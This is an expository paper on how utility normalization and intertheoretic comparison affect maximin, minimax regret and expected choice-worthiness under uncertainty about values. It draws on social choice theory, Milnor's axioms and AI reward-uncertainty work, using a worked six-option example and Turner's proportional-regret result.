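# Utility normalization and intertheoretic comparison for maximin and minimax regret over values

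## Value hypotheses, utility scales and worst-case rules

A value hypothesis is a possible answer to the question of what is valuable. Decision-makers often have several in mind and cannot tell which is right. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe a government considering a carbon tax. Its members know all the relevant facts, including that the tax would make present people worse off and future people better off. They are still unsure what to do because they don't know how much weight to give future people's interests relative to present people's. More thought may not settle the question. Well-read, reflective people still disagree about ethics, and people are generally overconfident. When experimental subjects claim to be 98% certain of something, they are wrong about 30% of the time.

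When choosing, an agent can treat each value hypothesis as a utility function, which gives every option a number, higher for better. The number for option a under hypothesis i is u_i(a). A cautious agent can choose the option whose lowest number across the hypotheses is highest. This choice depends on how the numbers under different hypotheses compare in size, which the preferences that the functions represent don't settle. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many ways to settle it, and these can lead to different choices.

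### Guarding against the worst hypothesis

The case for caution is clearest when someone has written down the wrong objective. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine a robot designer called Alice. With only lawns and dirt paths in mind, she writes a reward function, a rule that scores the robot's behaviour, to favour quick travel to a target and discourage driving on grass. The robot later meets lava, which her function scores arbitrarily, and drives into it.

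The remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants. Any reward function that would have produced the same good driving on grass and dirt remains a candidate, and some candidates penalize lava heavily. The robot samples candidates and looks for the route with the highest worst-case score across the sample. In simulated grid worlds with lava on 5% of the test map, it ran into lava less often than a robot that took Alice's function literally. It did better still when the planner could use a different worst candidate for each step of the route, probably because a small sample then needs only one candidate that penalizes lava, and no single candidate has to assign low reward to every kind of terrain at once. But such a robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as the giant pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention.

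*Be Considerate* (2021) similarly proposes rewarding an agent according to the lowest value that the next state has under any value function with non-zero probability. This may help to avoid rare disasters. Under this rule, a value function that is almost certainly wrong counts as much as the most likely one.

Much therefore depends on which hypotheses are on the list. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planning procedure turns that reward function into that behaviour, so behaviour alone rules out no reward function. An agent that maximizes a reward function compatible with the behaviour may still suffer at least half of the worst-case regret. Worst-case planning is therefore useful only to an agent that has some other reason to exclude hypotheses.

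### What a utility function fixes

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the usual way of attaching numbers to preferences, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. If an agent prefers reward b to reward a, we can arbitrarily set U(a) = 0 and U(b) = 1. Lotteries then determine the utilities of other rewards. Suppose the agent ranks c between a and b, and is indifferent between getting c for certain and a lottery that yields b with probability 1/5 and a otherwise. Then U(c) = 1/5. For a reward d that the agent prefers to b, the lottery is over a and d instead. If the agent is indifferent between getting b for certain and an even chance of a or d, then U(d) = 2.

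Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the method works exactly when the agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy a set of axioms. These include transitivity and independence, which requires that if A is at least as good as B, it remains so when each is mixed with the same C in the same proportion. They also proved that the resulting function is unique except for its unit and its zero. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, states that a function V represents the same preferences as U when V is a positive affine transformation of U, meaning V = k·U + c with k > 0. The expected value of V is then k times the expected value of U, plus c, so both functions rank lotteries in the same order.

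Temperature behaves in the same way. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit, and 20 degrees Celsius is 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The second temperature is twice the first in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, so "twice as warm" has no meaning unless a scale is specified. Equal differences remain equal, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same size as the step from 20 to 30 on either scale. Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same thing, so a formula converts one into the other. Comparing two value hypotheses is difficult because they come with no such formula.

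A utility scale is a choice of unit and zero point. If hypothesis i has unit size s_i and zero point z_i, the rescaled score of option a is (u_i(a) − z_i)/s_i. A normalization is a rule that picks s_i and z_i for each value hypothesis.

Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty mostly use the term *choice-worthiness* where economists use utility. MacAskill and colleagues define it as the strength of the reasons for choosing an option according to a moral theory. If a theory ranks differences between options as well as the options themselves, its choice-worthiness function has an arbitrary unit and zero, like a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function. Choice-worthiness need not mean the goodness of consequences. It can also reflect who is acting, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out, which matters for theories that forbid certain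 acts regardless of their results.

### Three decision rules

Let a and b range over the available options, and let p_i be the agent's credence (degree of belief) in hypothesis i.

- Maximin: choose the option a with the highest value of min_i u_i(a).
- Minimax regret: let R_i(a) = max_b u_i(b) − u_i(a), the regret of a under hypothesis i, and choose the option a with the lowest value of max_i R_i(a).
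- Maximizing expected choice-worthiness (MEC): choose the option a with the highest value of Σ_i p_i·u_i(a).

One weakness of maximin is that a hypothesis under which every option scores badly can determine the choice, even if the choice makes almost no difference under that hypothesis. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer minimax regret partly for this reason. They study agents that plan over many steps for a user who struggles to quantify preferences precisely, which leaves a set of possible reward functions. Minimax regret penalizes a policy (a plan that covers every situation the agent may meet) under a given reward function only if some other policy does better under that same function. A maximum regret of δ also guarantees that no other policy beats the chosen one by more than δ, whichever reward function in the set is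 the true one.

Maximin and minimax regret don't use credences, but maximizing expected choice-worthiness (MEC) does. MacAskill and colleagues defend MEC for cases in which the agent has well-defined credences and differences in choice-worthiness are comparable across theories. They allow that someone might argue for maximin, at least under uncertainty about matters of fact, when an agent has no idea what credences to assign.

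### Uncertainty about states and uncertainty about values

Worst-case rules come from a setting in which the utility scale is not a problem. Abraham Wald built his theory of statistical decisions around an agent who knows what it wants but not what the world is like. His *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) gives the example of an inspector who must accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods. The proportion of defective units is unknown, and inspecting every unit would cost too much. Accepting the batch is better if the proportion is below a certain value, and rejecting it is better otherwise.

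In *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Manski (2019) writes problems of this kind with a welfare function w(c, s), where c is an action and s a state of the world. Maximin picks the action with the highest min_s w(c, s), and minimax regret measures each action's shortfall from the best action within each state. All states share one w. The inspector's losses from accepting a bad lot and from rejecting a good one fall on the same person and are measured on the same scale. Changing the unit or the zero of w changes every entry in the table of actions and states in the same way, so the lowest entry in each row stays the lowest and the same action is still chosen.

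The classical setting is still in use. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), an agent with one reward function computes each policy's expected value in the worst environment its beliefs allow, then follows the policy with the highest value.

Worst-case rules have critics even when values share a common scale. According to Regan and Boutilier, the statistician Leonard Savage suggested minimax regret without endorsing it. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) counts minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of frequentist statistics. Manski, more mildly, sees no clearly best way to choose among undominated actions. An action is undominated if no alternative is at least as good in every state and better in some.

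When value hypotheses replace states, the formulas keep the same form, with u_i(a) in place of w(c, s). Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, make this substitution for a system whose user's utility function is unknown, and note that it is much more recent than the classical use of minimax regret. The substitution replaces the single function w with a separate u_i for each hypothesis. Each u_i has its own unit and zero, so one can multiply u1 by ten and leave u2 unchanged without misdescribing either hypothesis.

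The loss is easy to overlook in work on preference elicitation, because the candidate functions all describe one user and come from one set of questions. Regan and Boutilier's system asks whether the reward for a given step is at least b. This question presupposes a scale, which a choice between lotteries over fixed outcomes can supply. Two moral theories have no common set of questions to supply a shared scale. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues met the difficulty in their own planner. Moving the zero of a candidate reward function doesn't affect the choices of a robot that maximizes expected reward, but it can change those of a robot that guards against the worst candidate. They conclude that rewards are relative and need a reference point.

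### The six-option example

The table illustrates the rules with two value hypotheses, u1 and u2, and six options, including the status quo, S. An option's regret under a hypothesis is how far its score falls short of the best score under that hypothesis. The best score is 10 under both hypotheses, for A under u1 and for C under u2.

| Option | u1 | u2 | Lowest score | Regret under u1 | Regret under u2 | Largest regret |
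|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| S | 0 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| D | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| E | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

Maximin selects B, whose lowest score of 4 is higher than any other option's. Minimax regret also selects B, which has a maximum regret of 6, compared with 7 for A and 8 for C. MEC does not select B at any credence. With equal credences it selects A, which has an expected score of 6.5, compared with 6 for C and 4 for B. If the credence in u1 falls below 7/15, it selects C.

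D and E are worse than A under both hypotheses, and S is worse than B under both, so a sensible agent would choose none of them. The table includes them because some ways of setting a scale depend on which options are present.

Maximin and minimax regret both select B only because of the numbers chosen to represent the two sets of preferences. That choice is arbitrary, since other numbers would represent the same preferences equally well. If u2 is multiplied by ten, maximin selects A and minimax regret selects C.

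The agent in the example picks one option and, unless a passage says otherwise, may not randomize by, for example, tossing a coin between two options. This restriction matters because an even chance of A or C has an expected score of 6 under u1 and 6.5 under u2, which is better than B under both hypotheses. Likewise, in a worked example from Simon Fraser University, where losses depend on whether the day is sunny or rainy, the minimax choice is a randomized procedure once such procedures are allowed.

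### Levels and differences

The rules do not all need the same intertheoretic comparisons, or comparisons between value hypotheses. Maximin has to treat B's score of 4 under u1 as higher than A's score of 3 under u2 to rank B above A, which is a comparison of levels. MacAskill and colleagues call two theories level-comparable when it makes sense to say that one option's choice-worthiness on one theory is greater than, equal to or less than another option's on the other theory.

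Minimax regret ranks B above A because B falls short of the best option by 6 under each hypothesis, while A falls short by 7 under u2. This ranking assumes that a loss of 7 on the scale of u2 is larger than a loss of 6 on the scale of u1. It depends only on differences between scores, not on their absolute levels. Adding 100 to every score under u1 also raises the best score by 100, so each regret stays the same. The addition doesn't affect MEC's ranking either, since it raises every option's expected score by the same amount. Both rules need only what MacAskill and colleagues call unit-comparability, which makes the ratio between a difference on one theory and a difference on another meaningful. Maximin's choice, however, can change after such an addition. In this example, each option's lowest score becomes its score under u2, and C wins.

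Comparing differences is still hard, although it doesn't require a common zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an agent who can kill one innocent person to save five, and who divides credence evenly between classical utilitarianism and a theory that absolutely prohibits killing the innocent. The agent can't apply MEC without knowing whether four additional deaths matter more according to utilitarianism than breaking the prohibition does according to the other theory, and some philosophers doubt that there is any fact of the matter.

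## What separate rescaling does to maximin and minimax regret

Adding 5 to every score under u2 doesn't change the preferences that u2 represents, but it changes what maximin selects. A now scores 10 under u1 and 8 under u2, so its lowest score is 8. B's lowest score is still 4, its score under u1. Maximin therefore selects A instead of B. Minimax regret still selects B, because adding a constant to every score under u2 leaves every regret unchanged.

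B's win under maximin was already fragile, since it holds only if the constant added to u2 is between −2 and 1. Maximin selects A if the constant is above 1 and C if it is below −2.

Doubling u2 changes which option each rule selects. The scores under u1 and u2 become 10 and 6 for A, 4 and 8 for B, and 2 and 20 for C, so maximin selects A. The regrets under u2 also double, to 14 for A and 12 for B. C's regret is 0 under u2 and 8 under u1, so minimax regret selects C. The table shows the results of multiplying u2 by other factors while leaving u1 unchanged.

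| Factor applied to u2 | Maximin selects | Minimax regret selects |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | C | A |
| Between 1/2 and 6/7 | B | A |
| Between 6/7 and 4/3 | B | B |
| Above 4/3 | A | C |

As the factor grows, maximin moves towards A, the favourite of u1, and minimax regret moves towards C, the favourite of u2.

Multiplying a hypothesis's positive scores by a large factor has opposite effects under the two rules, because maximin judges an option by its lowest score and minimax regret judges it by its largest regret. Say that a hypothesis binds on an option when it supplies the score or regret by which the rule judges that option. Under maximin, the rescaled hypothesis binds less because its scores are now seldom the lowest. Under minimax regret, it binds more because the same factor enlarges its regrets, so they are more often the largest. Someone who writes u2 in big numbers to make it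 count for more will therefore get the reverse under maximin. The effect on maximin depends on the scores being positive. If every score under u2 were negative, doubling them would lower them all, and u2 would bind more.

### Writing the zero and the unit into the rule

Maximin with an explicit scale tells the agent to choose the option a with the highest value of

min_i (u_i(a) − z_i)/s_i,

where z_i and s_i are again the zero point and the unit size, and s_i must be positive. Doubling u2 has the same effect as halving s_2, and adding 5 to u2 has the same effect as lowering z_2 by 5. Plain maximin sets every z_i to 0 and every s_i to 1, whatever numbers happen to represent the hypotheses.

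A better method works out z_i and s_i from the utility functions themselves. Suppose someone replaces each u_i by u_i′ = k_i·u_i + c_i, with every k_i above 0 and with different values of k_i and c_i for different hypotheses. The choice will survive if the method meets two conditions:

- The zero transforms as the utility does, so that z_i′ = k_i·z_i + c_i.
- The unit changes only by the factor, so that s_i′ = k_i·s_i.

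The new score of option a is then

(u_i′(a) − z_i′)/s_i′ = (k_i·u_i(a) + c_i − k_i·z_i − c_i)/(k_i·s_i) = (u_i(a) − z_i)/s_i.

The constant c_i cancels in the subtraction and the factor k_i cancels in the division. Every option keeps the same scores, so its lowest score is unchanged and the agent makes the same choice.

The zero can be the score of a named option, or the lowest, highest or average score. The unit can be the gap between two scores, but not the highest score itself, because adding a constant changes that score. In the original example, dividing each utility function by its own highest score leaves B as the maximin choice. If we first add 5 to u2, the same method divides u2 by 15. A then scores 1 and 0.53, B scores 0.4 and 0.6, and maximin selects A.

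Meeting the two conditions keeps the choice from depending on arbitrary numbers, but it doesn't show which normalization is right. Suppose the zero is the lowest score under each hypothesis. If the unit is the gap between A and C, which is 8 under u1 and 7 under u2, both maximin and minimax regret select B. If the unit is the gap between A and B, which is 6 under u1 and 1 under u2, maximin selects A and minimax regret selects C. Both normalizations satisfy the conditions, so an agent needs some further reason to prefer one.

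### Minimax regret as a choice of zero

The regret of option a on the rescaled utilities is (max_b u_i(b) − u_i(a))/s_i. The zero point has dropped out, because it appears in both the best score and the score of a. Minimizing the largest regret is the same as maximizing the lowest value of

(u_i(a) − max_b u_i(b))/s_i,

which is the general rule with z_i set at the score of the best option under hypothesis i. In the example, each score is the option's regret with a minus sign, so B has the highest of the lowest scores, at −6. All of the scores are zero or negative, which is why a larger factor makes a hypothesis bind more under minimax regret.

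In *Individual decision making under uncertainty*, Luce and Raiffa (1957) derive this equivalence for uncertainty about states of the world. They compare an act that yields 0 in one state and 100 in another with an act that yields 1 in both. Maximin picks the second act, and would still do so if the 1 shrank to 0.00001 and the 100 grew to a million. Subtracting the best entry in each state leaves the first act with −1 and 0 and the second with 0 and −99, so maximin on the new table picks the first. Luce and Raiffa defend the subtraction by imagining that the decision-maker will receive a $10 bonus in one state, whatever he chooses. The bonus seems to give him no reason to change his choice.

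Adding a constant to every score under one hypothesis therefore doesn't change which option minimax regret chooses, and neither does reward shaping (changes to a reward function made to speed up learning) that amounts to adding a constant. The choice still depends on the units used for each hypothesis. One way to deal with this is to divide each regret by the range of scores under its hypothesis, which gives a proportional regret.

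Other choices of zero would also remove the problem of shifts. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, describe maximin joy, a rule that scores each option by how far it is above the worst one available in each state. The lowest score in the six-option example is already 0 under both hypotheses, so maximin joy selects B, as maximin does. Adding 5 to u2 doesn't change this, because the worst score rises too, but doubling u2 makes the rule select A. Measuring from the best option, as minimax regret does, is equally safe from shifts but responds to a change of unit in the opposite way.

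The statistician Herman Chernoff, whom Luce and Raiffa quote, doubted that utility differences measure regret even on a single scale. He wrote that nobody had shown that a drop in utility from 5 to 3 is equivalent to a drop from 11 to 9. The doubt is greater with several value hypotheses, because the 5 and the 11 may be on different scales.

### Milnor's axioms

Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) tests rules for choosing under complete uncertainty against a set of general conditions. Luce and Raiffa present the ten axioms as he published them in 1954. Each rule has to rank the rows of a table in which the rows are options and the columns are states. Maximin satisfies every axiom except column linearity, which requires that adding a constant to every entry in one column not change the ranking. Minimax regret satisfies every axiom except row adjunction, which requires that adding a new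 row not change the ranking of the old ones.

Column linearity covers changes such as adding 5 to u2. Whether the axiom is reasonable for states was disputed. Luce and Raiffa give an example against it in which one act yields 0 in the first state and −9 in the second, while another yields −10 and 0. A somewhat pessimistic person may worry more about the first state and choose the first act. Suppose there is now only an even chance that this choice will matter, and that otherwise he will get 1000 in the first state and 0 in the second, whatever he does. The expected payoffs become 500 and −4.5 for the first act, and 495 and 0 for the second. The second state is now more worrying, so he may switch to the second act. Luce and Raiffa reply that the same reasoning would make him prefer payoffs of 100 and 0 to payoffs of 500 and −0.01, which seems wrong.

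The case for column linearity is much stronger for value hypotheses than for states. A bonus of 1000 in one state leaves a person better off in that state than in the others, but adding 5 to u2 makes nothing better under u2. A pessimist therefore has no reason to worry less about u2 after the addition, and the argument against the axiom fails unless the zero of u2 has some meaning of its own.

Minimax regret violates row adjunction because it measures regret from the best available score under each hypothesis. A new option that is best under some hypothesis raises that score, even if the agent would never choose the option. Luce and Raiffa illustrate this with three states and two acts, which yield (0, 10, 4) and (5, 2, 10). Their largest regrets are 6 and 8, so the rule selects the first. Adding a third act that yields (10, 5, 1) changes the largest regrets to 10, 8 and 9, so the rule now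 selects the second. Chernoff considered this a very serious objection. Minimax regret does satisfy a weaker axiom, under which adding a dominated option changes nothing, because such an option never raises the best score under any hypothesis. D and E therefore do not affect its choice.

One repair is to compare the options two at a time and measure regret only within each pair, but Luce and Raiffa show that these comparisons can form a cycle. In their example, the third act beats the first, the first beats the second, and the second beats the third, so no act is best. The six-option example happens to contain no cycle, and the pairwise version selects A.

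Milnor's list also includes column duplication, an axiom that favours worst-case rules. It requires that repeating a column not change the ranking. Maximin and minimax regret satisfy it, but a rule that averages the columns with equal weights does not. If we add a copy of u2 to the six-option example as a third hypothesis, the equal-weight average selects C instead of A, while maximin and minimax regret still select B. An agent that can't say whether two similar moral theories count as one hypothesis or two has some reason to care about this axiom.

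Milnor requires that a rule's choices stay the same when the same change of unit and zero is applied to the whole table. Uncertainty about states calls for nothing more, and none of his axioms covers separate changes of unit. In the six-option example, maximin, minimax regret and equal-weight averaging all change their choices when u2 is doubled and u1 is left unchanged.

Puppe and Schlag found that Milnor's derivation of maximin also assumes that the ranges of possible payoffs in different states overlap. Only his symmetry axiom, which says that the labels of states don't matter, compares payoffs across states. This axiom doesn't constrain the ranking if the possible payoffs in one state are all lower than those in another. Suppose that one state can yield only 0 or 1, while the other can yield only 10, 20 or 25. Then Milnor's axioms permit a rule that judges acts only by their payoffs in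 the better state. Puppe and Schlag add a condition on mixing options with a constant payoff, and show that the axioms then single out maximin only if the ranges overlap. The derivations of minimax regret and maximin joy also need the overlap, although both rules use only payoff differences within a state.

When one utility function covers all the states, whether their utility ranges overlap is a fact about the world, but for two value hypotheses it depends on the numbers chosen to represent each one's preferences. For example, u1 and u2 both run from 0 to 10, but adding 100 to u1 separates their ranges completely without changing the preferences. Milnor's argument for maximin therefore can't be used to compare value hypotheses until they have been put on a common scale by some other method.

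### Hypotheses in place of people

Economists faced the problem of separate scales when they tried to rank social policies by the preferences of several people. The table is the same, with people as the columns. Luce and Raiffa noted that this problem resembles uncertainty about states, except that people's utilities have no common scale until someone supplies one. The same is true of the utilities of value hypotheses.

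The best-known result in the field is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951, which concerns rules that turn any set of individual preference orders over three or more options into one social order. Two of its conditions are hard to object to. If everyone prefers x to y, society should too, and no one should be a dictator, whose preferences prevail whatever the others want. A further condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, says that the social ranking of x and y should depend only on how people rank x and y. Arrow proved that no rule meets all of the conditions.

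Arrow's rules use only preference orders. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities also contain information about the strength of preferences, but Arrow's conclusion still holds with them if each person's unit and zero can change separately, which rules out comparisons between people. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) reports that Amartya Sen showed this in 1970.

The six-option example shows why. Under independence, a rule's ranking of A and C can depend only on their four utilities, which are 10 and 2 under u1 and 3 and 10 under u2. If the rule also ignores separate changes of unit and zero, rescaling these numbers can't change the ranking. Dividing u1 by 8 and subtracting 1/4 turns the 10 and 2 into 1 and 0, and multiplying by 1,000 then gives 1,000 and 0. The gap between A and C under u1 can therefore have any positive size, and so can the gap between C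 and A under u2. The rule can use only the order of the options, with A above C under u1 and below it under u2. As d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) put it in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, a comparison of gains needs at least three measurements, and independence allows only two. Since the utilities now provide no more information than preference orders, Arrow's theorem applies.

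An agent that met these conditions would have to let one value hypothesis decide every case in which that hypothesis isn't indifferent. Luce and Raiffa describe the version in which a second dictator decides when the first is indifferent, then a third, and so on. They also note that asking only for a set of best options, rather than a full ranking, does not avoid the impossibility. The theorem assumes that the rule must handle every possible list of utility functions, so an agent with one fixed pair of hypotheses and one decision to make can choose B without contradiction. The theorem applies when the agent wants a general method for cases it has not yet seen.

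### Which comparisons each rule needs

Sen, d'Aspremont and Gevers, and Kevin Roberts (in papers published in 1980) classified rules by which changes to utilities leave their results the same. If a change never affects a rule's results, the rule doesn't use the information that the change destroys. The table applies this method to value hypotheses, and its last two rows follow from the calculations above.

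| Rule | Changes that never affect the result | Comparisons required | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hypothesis always decides | Any change that preserves order, separate for each hypothesis | None | Satisfied |
| Maximin and leximin | Any change that preserves order, the same for all hypotheses | Levels | Satisfied |
| Sum of utilities, and MEC with fixed credences | A separate shift for each hypothesis, with one common factor | Differences | Satisfied |
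| Minimax regret | A separate shift for each hypothesis, with one common factor | Differences | Violated |
| Maximin with z_i and s_i worked out from the utilities as above | A separate shift and a separate factor for each hypothesis | Those that the normalization supplies | Violated |

Leximin is maximin with a tie-breaking rule. If two options have the same lowest score, it compares their second-lowest scores, and so on upwards. Without this rule, maximin can rank an option equal to one that dominates it. In the six-option example, S and D tie under maximin because each has a lowest score of 0. Leximin ranks D above S because D's other score is 9 and S's is 3.

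D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that a shared zero adds no comparability if the units remain separate. Suppose that a rule's output stays the same when each hypothesis's utility function is multiplied by a separate factor, and when the same constant is added to every function. We can divide u2 by 6, add 1 to both functions, multiply u2 by 6, and subtract 1 from both. None of these steps changes the output, but together they leave u1 where it began and raise u2 by 5. The output must therefore also stay the same when u2 alone is shifted. The proof requires the common zero to be free to move. If an agent has a reason to fix the zero in one place, such as the status quo, adding 1 to both functions may change the output, and the argument fails.

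D'Aspremont and Gevers also show how much depends on which comparisons are available. They consider rules that satisfy independence, always rank an option above any it dominates, and treat all columns alike. If such a rule is also unaffected by adding a separate constant to each column and multiplying all columns by a common positive factor, it must rank options by the sum of utilities. If it is instead unaffected by applying the same order-preserving change to all columns, two more conditions lead to leximin. People who are indifferent between all the options must have no influence, and the rule must not be the one that always favours the best-off. Summing also satisfies these two conditions, so the difference between the two rules comes entirely from which comparisons are possible. Fairly mild assumptions therefore push an agent that thinks only levels are comparable towards leximin.

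The result is less mild than the assumptions, because leximin gives priority to the worst-off person even when everyone else would benefit from the opposite choice. Applied to value hypotheses, it would give the same priority to the hypothesis with the lowest scores, however many others favored a different option. The condition of treating all columns alike is also harder to accept for hypotheses than for people, since an agent that is 90% confident in u1 has a reason to treat it differently from u2.

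Summing weighted utilities also requires comparisons between them. Gajdos and Kandil (2006), in *The Ignorant Observer*, recall Sen and John Weymark's objection to John Harsanyi's argument for averaging utilities, which is that the weights have no meaning unless the utilities are comparable. In the six-option example, giving equal weights to u1 and a doubled u2 produces the same ranking as giving weights of 1/3 and 2/3 to the original functions, so an agent can't tell from the ranking whether the second hypothesis received more credence or was just measured on a larger scale.

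### What a normalization gives up

A normalization that meets the two conditions on z_i and s_i makes a rule unaffected by separate rescaling. By Sen's result, the rule must then break one of Arrow's other conditions. Few people would accept a dictatorship, or a rule that picks an option everyone considers worse than another, which leaves independence as the condition to give up. A normalization breaks independence by design, because the scores for A and B alone don't supply enough information to fix the zero and the unit.

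One normalization sets the lowest score under each hypothesis to zero and uses the gap between A and C as the unit. A's lowest normalized score across the hypotheses is then 0.43 and B's is 0.5, so maximin ranks B above A. If C's score under u2 falls from 10 to 3.5, the unit of u2 shrinks from 7 to 0.5, and the normalized scores of A and B under u2 become 6 and 8. A's lowest score is now 1.25, which comes from u1, while B's is still 0.5. Maximin therefore ranks A above B, although the scores of A and B before normalization are unchanged under both hypotheses.

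Minimax regret violates independence (row adjunction) even without a full normalization. It ignores separate shifts and treats all columns alike. If it also satisfied independence and ranked every option above those it dominates, it would rank options by their sum of utilities. It therefore has to violate independence to remove the problem of zeros and remain a worst-case rule.

How serious this drawback is depends on whether the other options really are irrelevant. Luce and Raiffa imagine two people in similar economic positions. One prefers x to y and the other prefers y to x, so neither option seems better. Then we learn how each person ranks x and y against sums of money that both would gain or lose. The first places x and y between a gain of $1 and a loss of $1. The second would rather have y than a gain of $1,000, and would rather lose $1,000 than have x. The money isn't on offer, but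 it hardly seems irrelevant, and most people would now favour y. The two people may, of course, exaggerate once they realize what the questions are for. This risk is smaller for an agent that compares its own value hypotheses, because nobody is reporting preferences in order to win.

Comparing strengths in this way assumes something about how the two people value money. Luce and Raiffa conclude more generally that using the strength of preferences requires assuming a link between the scales. This link may be a shared unit, a shared base of reference or both, and it doesn't follow from the preferences themselves.

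Gajdos and Kandil accept such a bond and derive a rule from it. They consider an impartial observer who must rank social policies without knowing which member of society he will be. Harsanyi gave the observer an equal chance of being anyone, which leads to the average. John Rawls rejected the use of probabilities here and arrived at maximin. Gajdos and Kandil represent the observer's ignorance by the set of all possible probability distributions. Under their strictest axioms the observer ranks policies by

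θ·(lowest utility) + (1 − θ)·(average utility),

where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that is fixed for a given observer, and where each person's utility runs from 0 for the worst available lottery over policies to 1 for the best. Harsanyi's rule is the case θ = 0 and Rawls's is the case θ = 1. The axioms allow every value in between, and Gajdos and Kandil favour a genuine mixture.

The rule applies directly to the six-option example when value hypotheses take the place of people. Both functions there already run from 0 to 10, and dividing them by 10 doesn't change the ranking. On the original numbers, A scores 6.5 − 3.5θ and B scores 4, so the agent selects A if θ is below 5/7 and B if it is above. C is never selected because its score, 6 − 4θ, is always lower than A's.

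## Range normalization between the best and the worst option

Gajdos and Kandil give each person a utility of 0 for the worst available lottery and 1 for the best. In work on comparing people's utilities, this scale goes by the name of the zero-one rule. For value hypothesis i, it gives option a the score

v_i(a) = (u_i(a) − min_b u_i(b)) / (max_b u_i(b) − min_b u_i(b)).

The zero point is the lowest available score, and the unit is the range, which is the highest score minus the lowest. Both meet the two conditions on z_i and s_i, so doubling u2 or adding 5 to it leaves every normalized score unchanged.

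The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed the same scale for moral theories in 2000. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* quotes his Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. It tells the agent to treat the highest degrees of moral rightness that competing theories assign to the possible actions in a situation as equal, and to treat the lowest degrees as equal too. If a theory ranks all the actions as equally right, the agent should count them all as maximally right according to that theory. Lockhart was one of the defenders of maximizing expected choice-worthiness, but a worst-case rule can use his scale as well:

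1. Find the best and the worst available option under each hypothesis.
2. Give them scores of 1 and 0, and place the other options between them in proportion.
3. Choose the option whose lowest score across the hypotheses is highest.

In the six-option example, S is the worst option under u1 and D is the worst under u2. Both functions range from 0 to 10, so normalizing them only divides every score by 10.

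| Option | v1 | v2 | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| S | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

An agent that acts over many steps chooses between policies, and there are usually too many to list, so for each hypothesis it has to solve two planning problems, one to find the highest value that any policy achieves and one to find the lowest. The same planner can solve both, because the worst policy for a reward function R is the best policy for −R, as Turner (2022) points out in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. With ten hypotheses, the agent has to solve twenty planning problems before it starts to look for the maximin policy. Sampling random policies would take less compute, but a sample will often miss the highest and lowest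 values.

### Why maximin and minimax regret agree

On this scale, maximin and minimax regret always rank the options in the same order. The best option under each hypothesis scores 1, so the regret of option a under hypothesis i is 1 − v_i(a). Its largest regret is

max_i (1 − v_i(a)) = 1 − min_i v_i(a).

The option with the highest minimum score therefore has the smallest maximum regret. In the example, both rules select B, whose minimum score is 0.4 and whose maximum regret is 0.6.

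The proof uses only the fact that the best option has the same score under every hypothesis. Any normalization with this property makes maximin and minimax regret agree, whatever score it gives the worst option. The original numbers already had this property, since the best score was 10 under both hypotheses. Doubling u2 removed it, which is why the rules then selected different options. Range normalization reverses the doubling, so both rules select B again.

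The agreement also answers Regan and Boutilier's complaint that, under maximin, a hypothesis can determine the choice just because every option scores badly under it. After normalization, at least one option scores 1 under each hypothesis. An agent that accepts the scale no longer has to choose between maximizing the lowest score and minimizing the largest shortfall from the best option.

### Proportional regret and the one-half theorem

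Turner arrives at the same quantity by trying to free regret from its dependence on the unit of reward. Dividing the regret by the optimal value achieves this, but the result then changes when someone adds a constant to the reward. Turner therefore divides by the range:

proportional regret of π under R = (V*_R − V^π_R) / (V*_R − V^min_R).

Here V^π_R is the expected value of following policy π from the starting state, and V*_R and V^min_R are the highest and lowest values that any policy achieves from there. If the highest and lowest values are equal, Turner sets the proportional regret to 0. Otherwise it is the policy's shortfall from the highest value, divided by the range between the highest and lowest values. This equals 1 minus the policy's normalized score, and both are unchanged by positive affine transformations of the reward function.

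Turner then proves a limit on what caution can achieve. Suppose that the set of candidate reward functions contains both R and a reversed version of it, −mR + b, with m above 0, and that some policies do better than others under R. Then every policy has a worst-case proportional regret of at least one half. The proof takes two steps:

- Reversing R turns its best policy into the worst and its worst into the best, so a policy with proportional regret x under R has proportional regret 1 − x under the reversed function.
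- Since x and 1 − x add up to 1, the larger of them is at least 1/2.

Turner illustrates the theorem with an agent that can move between two states. One reward function rewards it for being in the first state and the other for being in the second. The best it can do is alternate, which loses half of the attainable value under each function.

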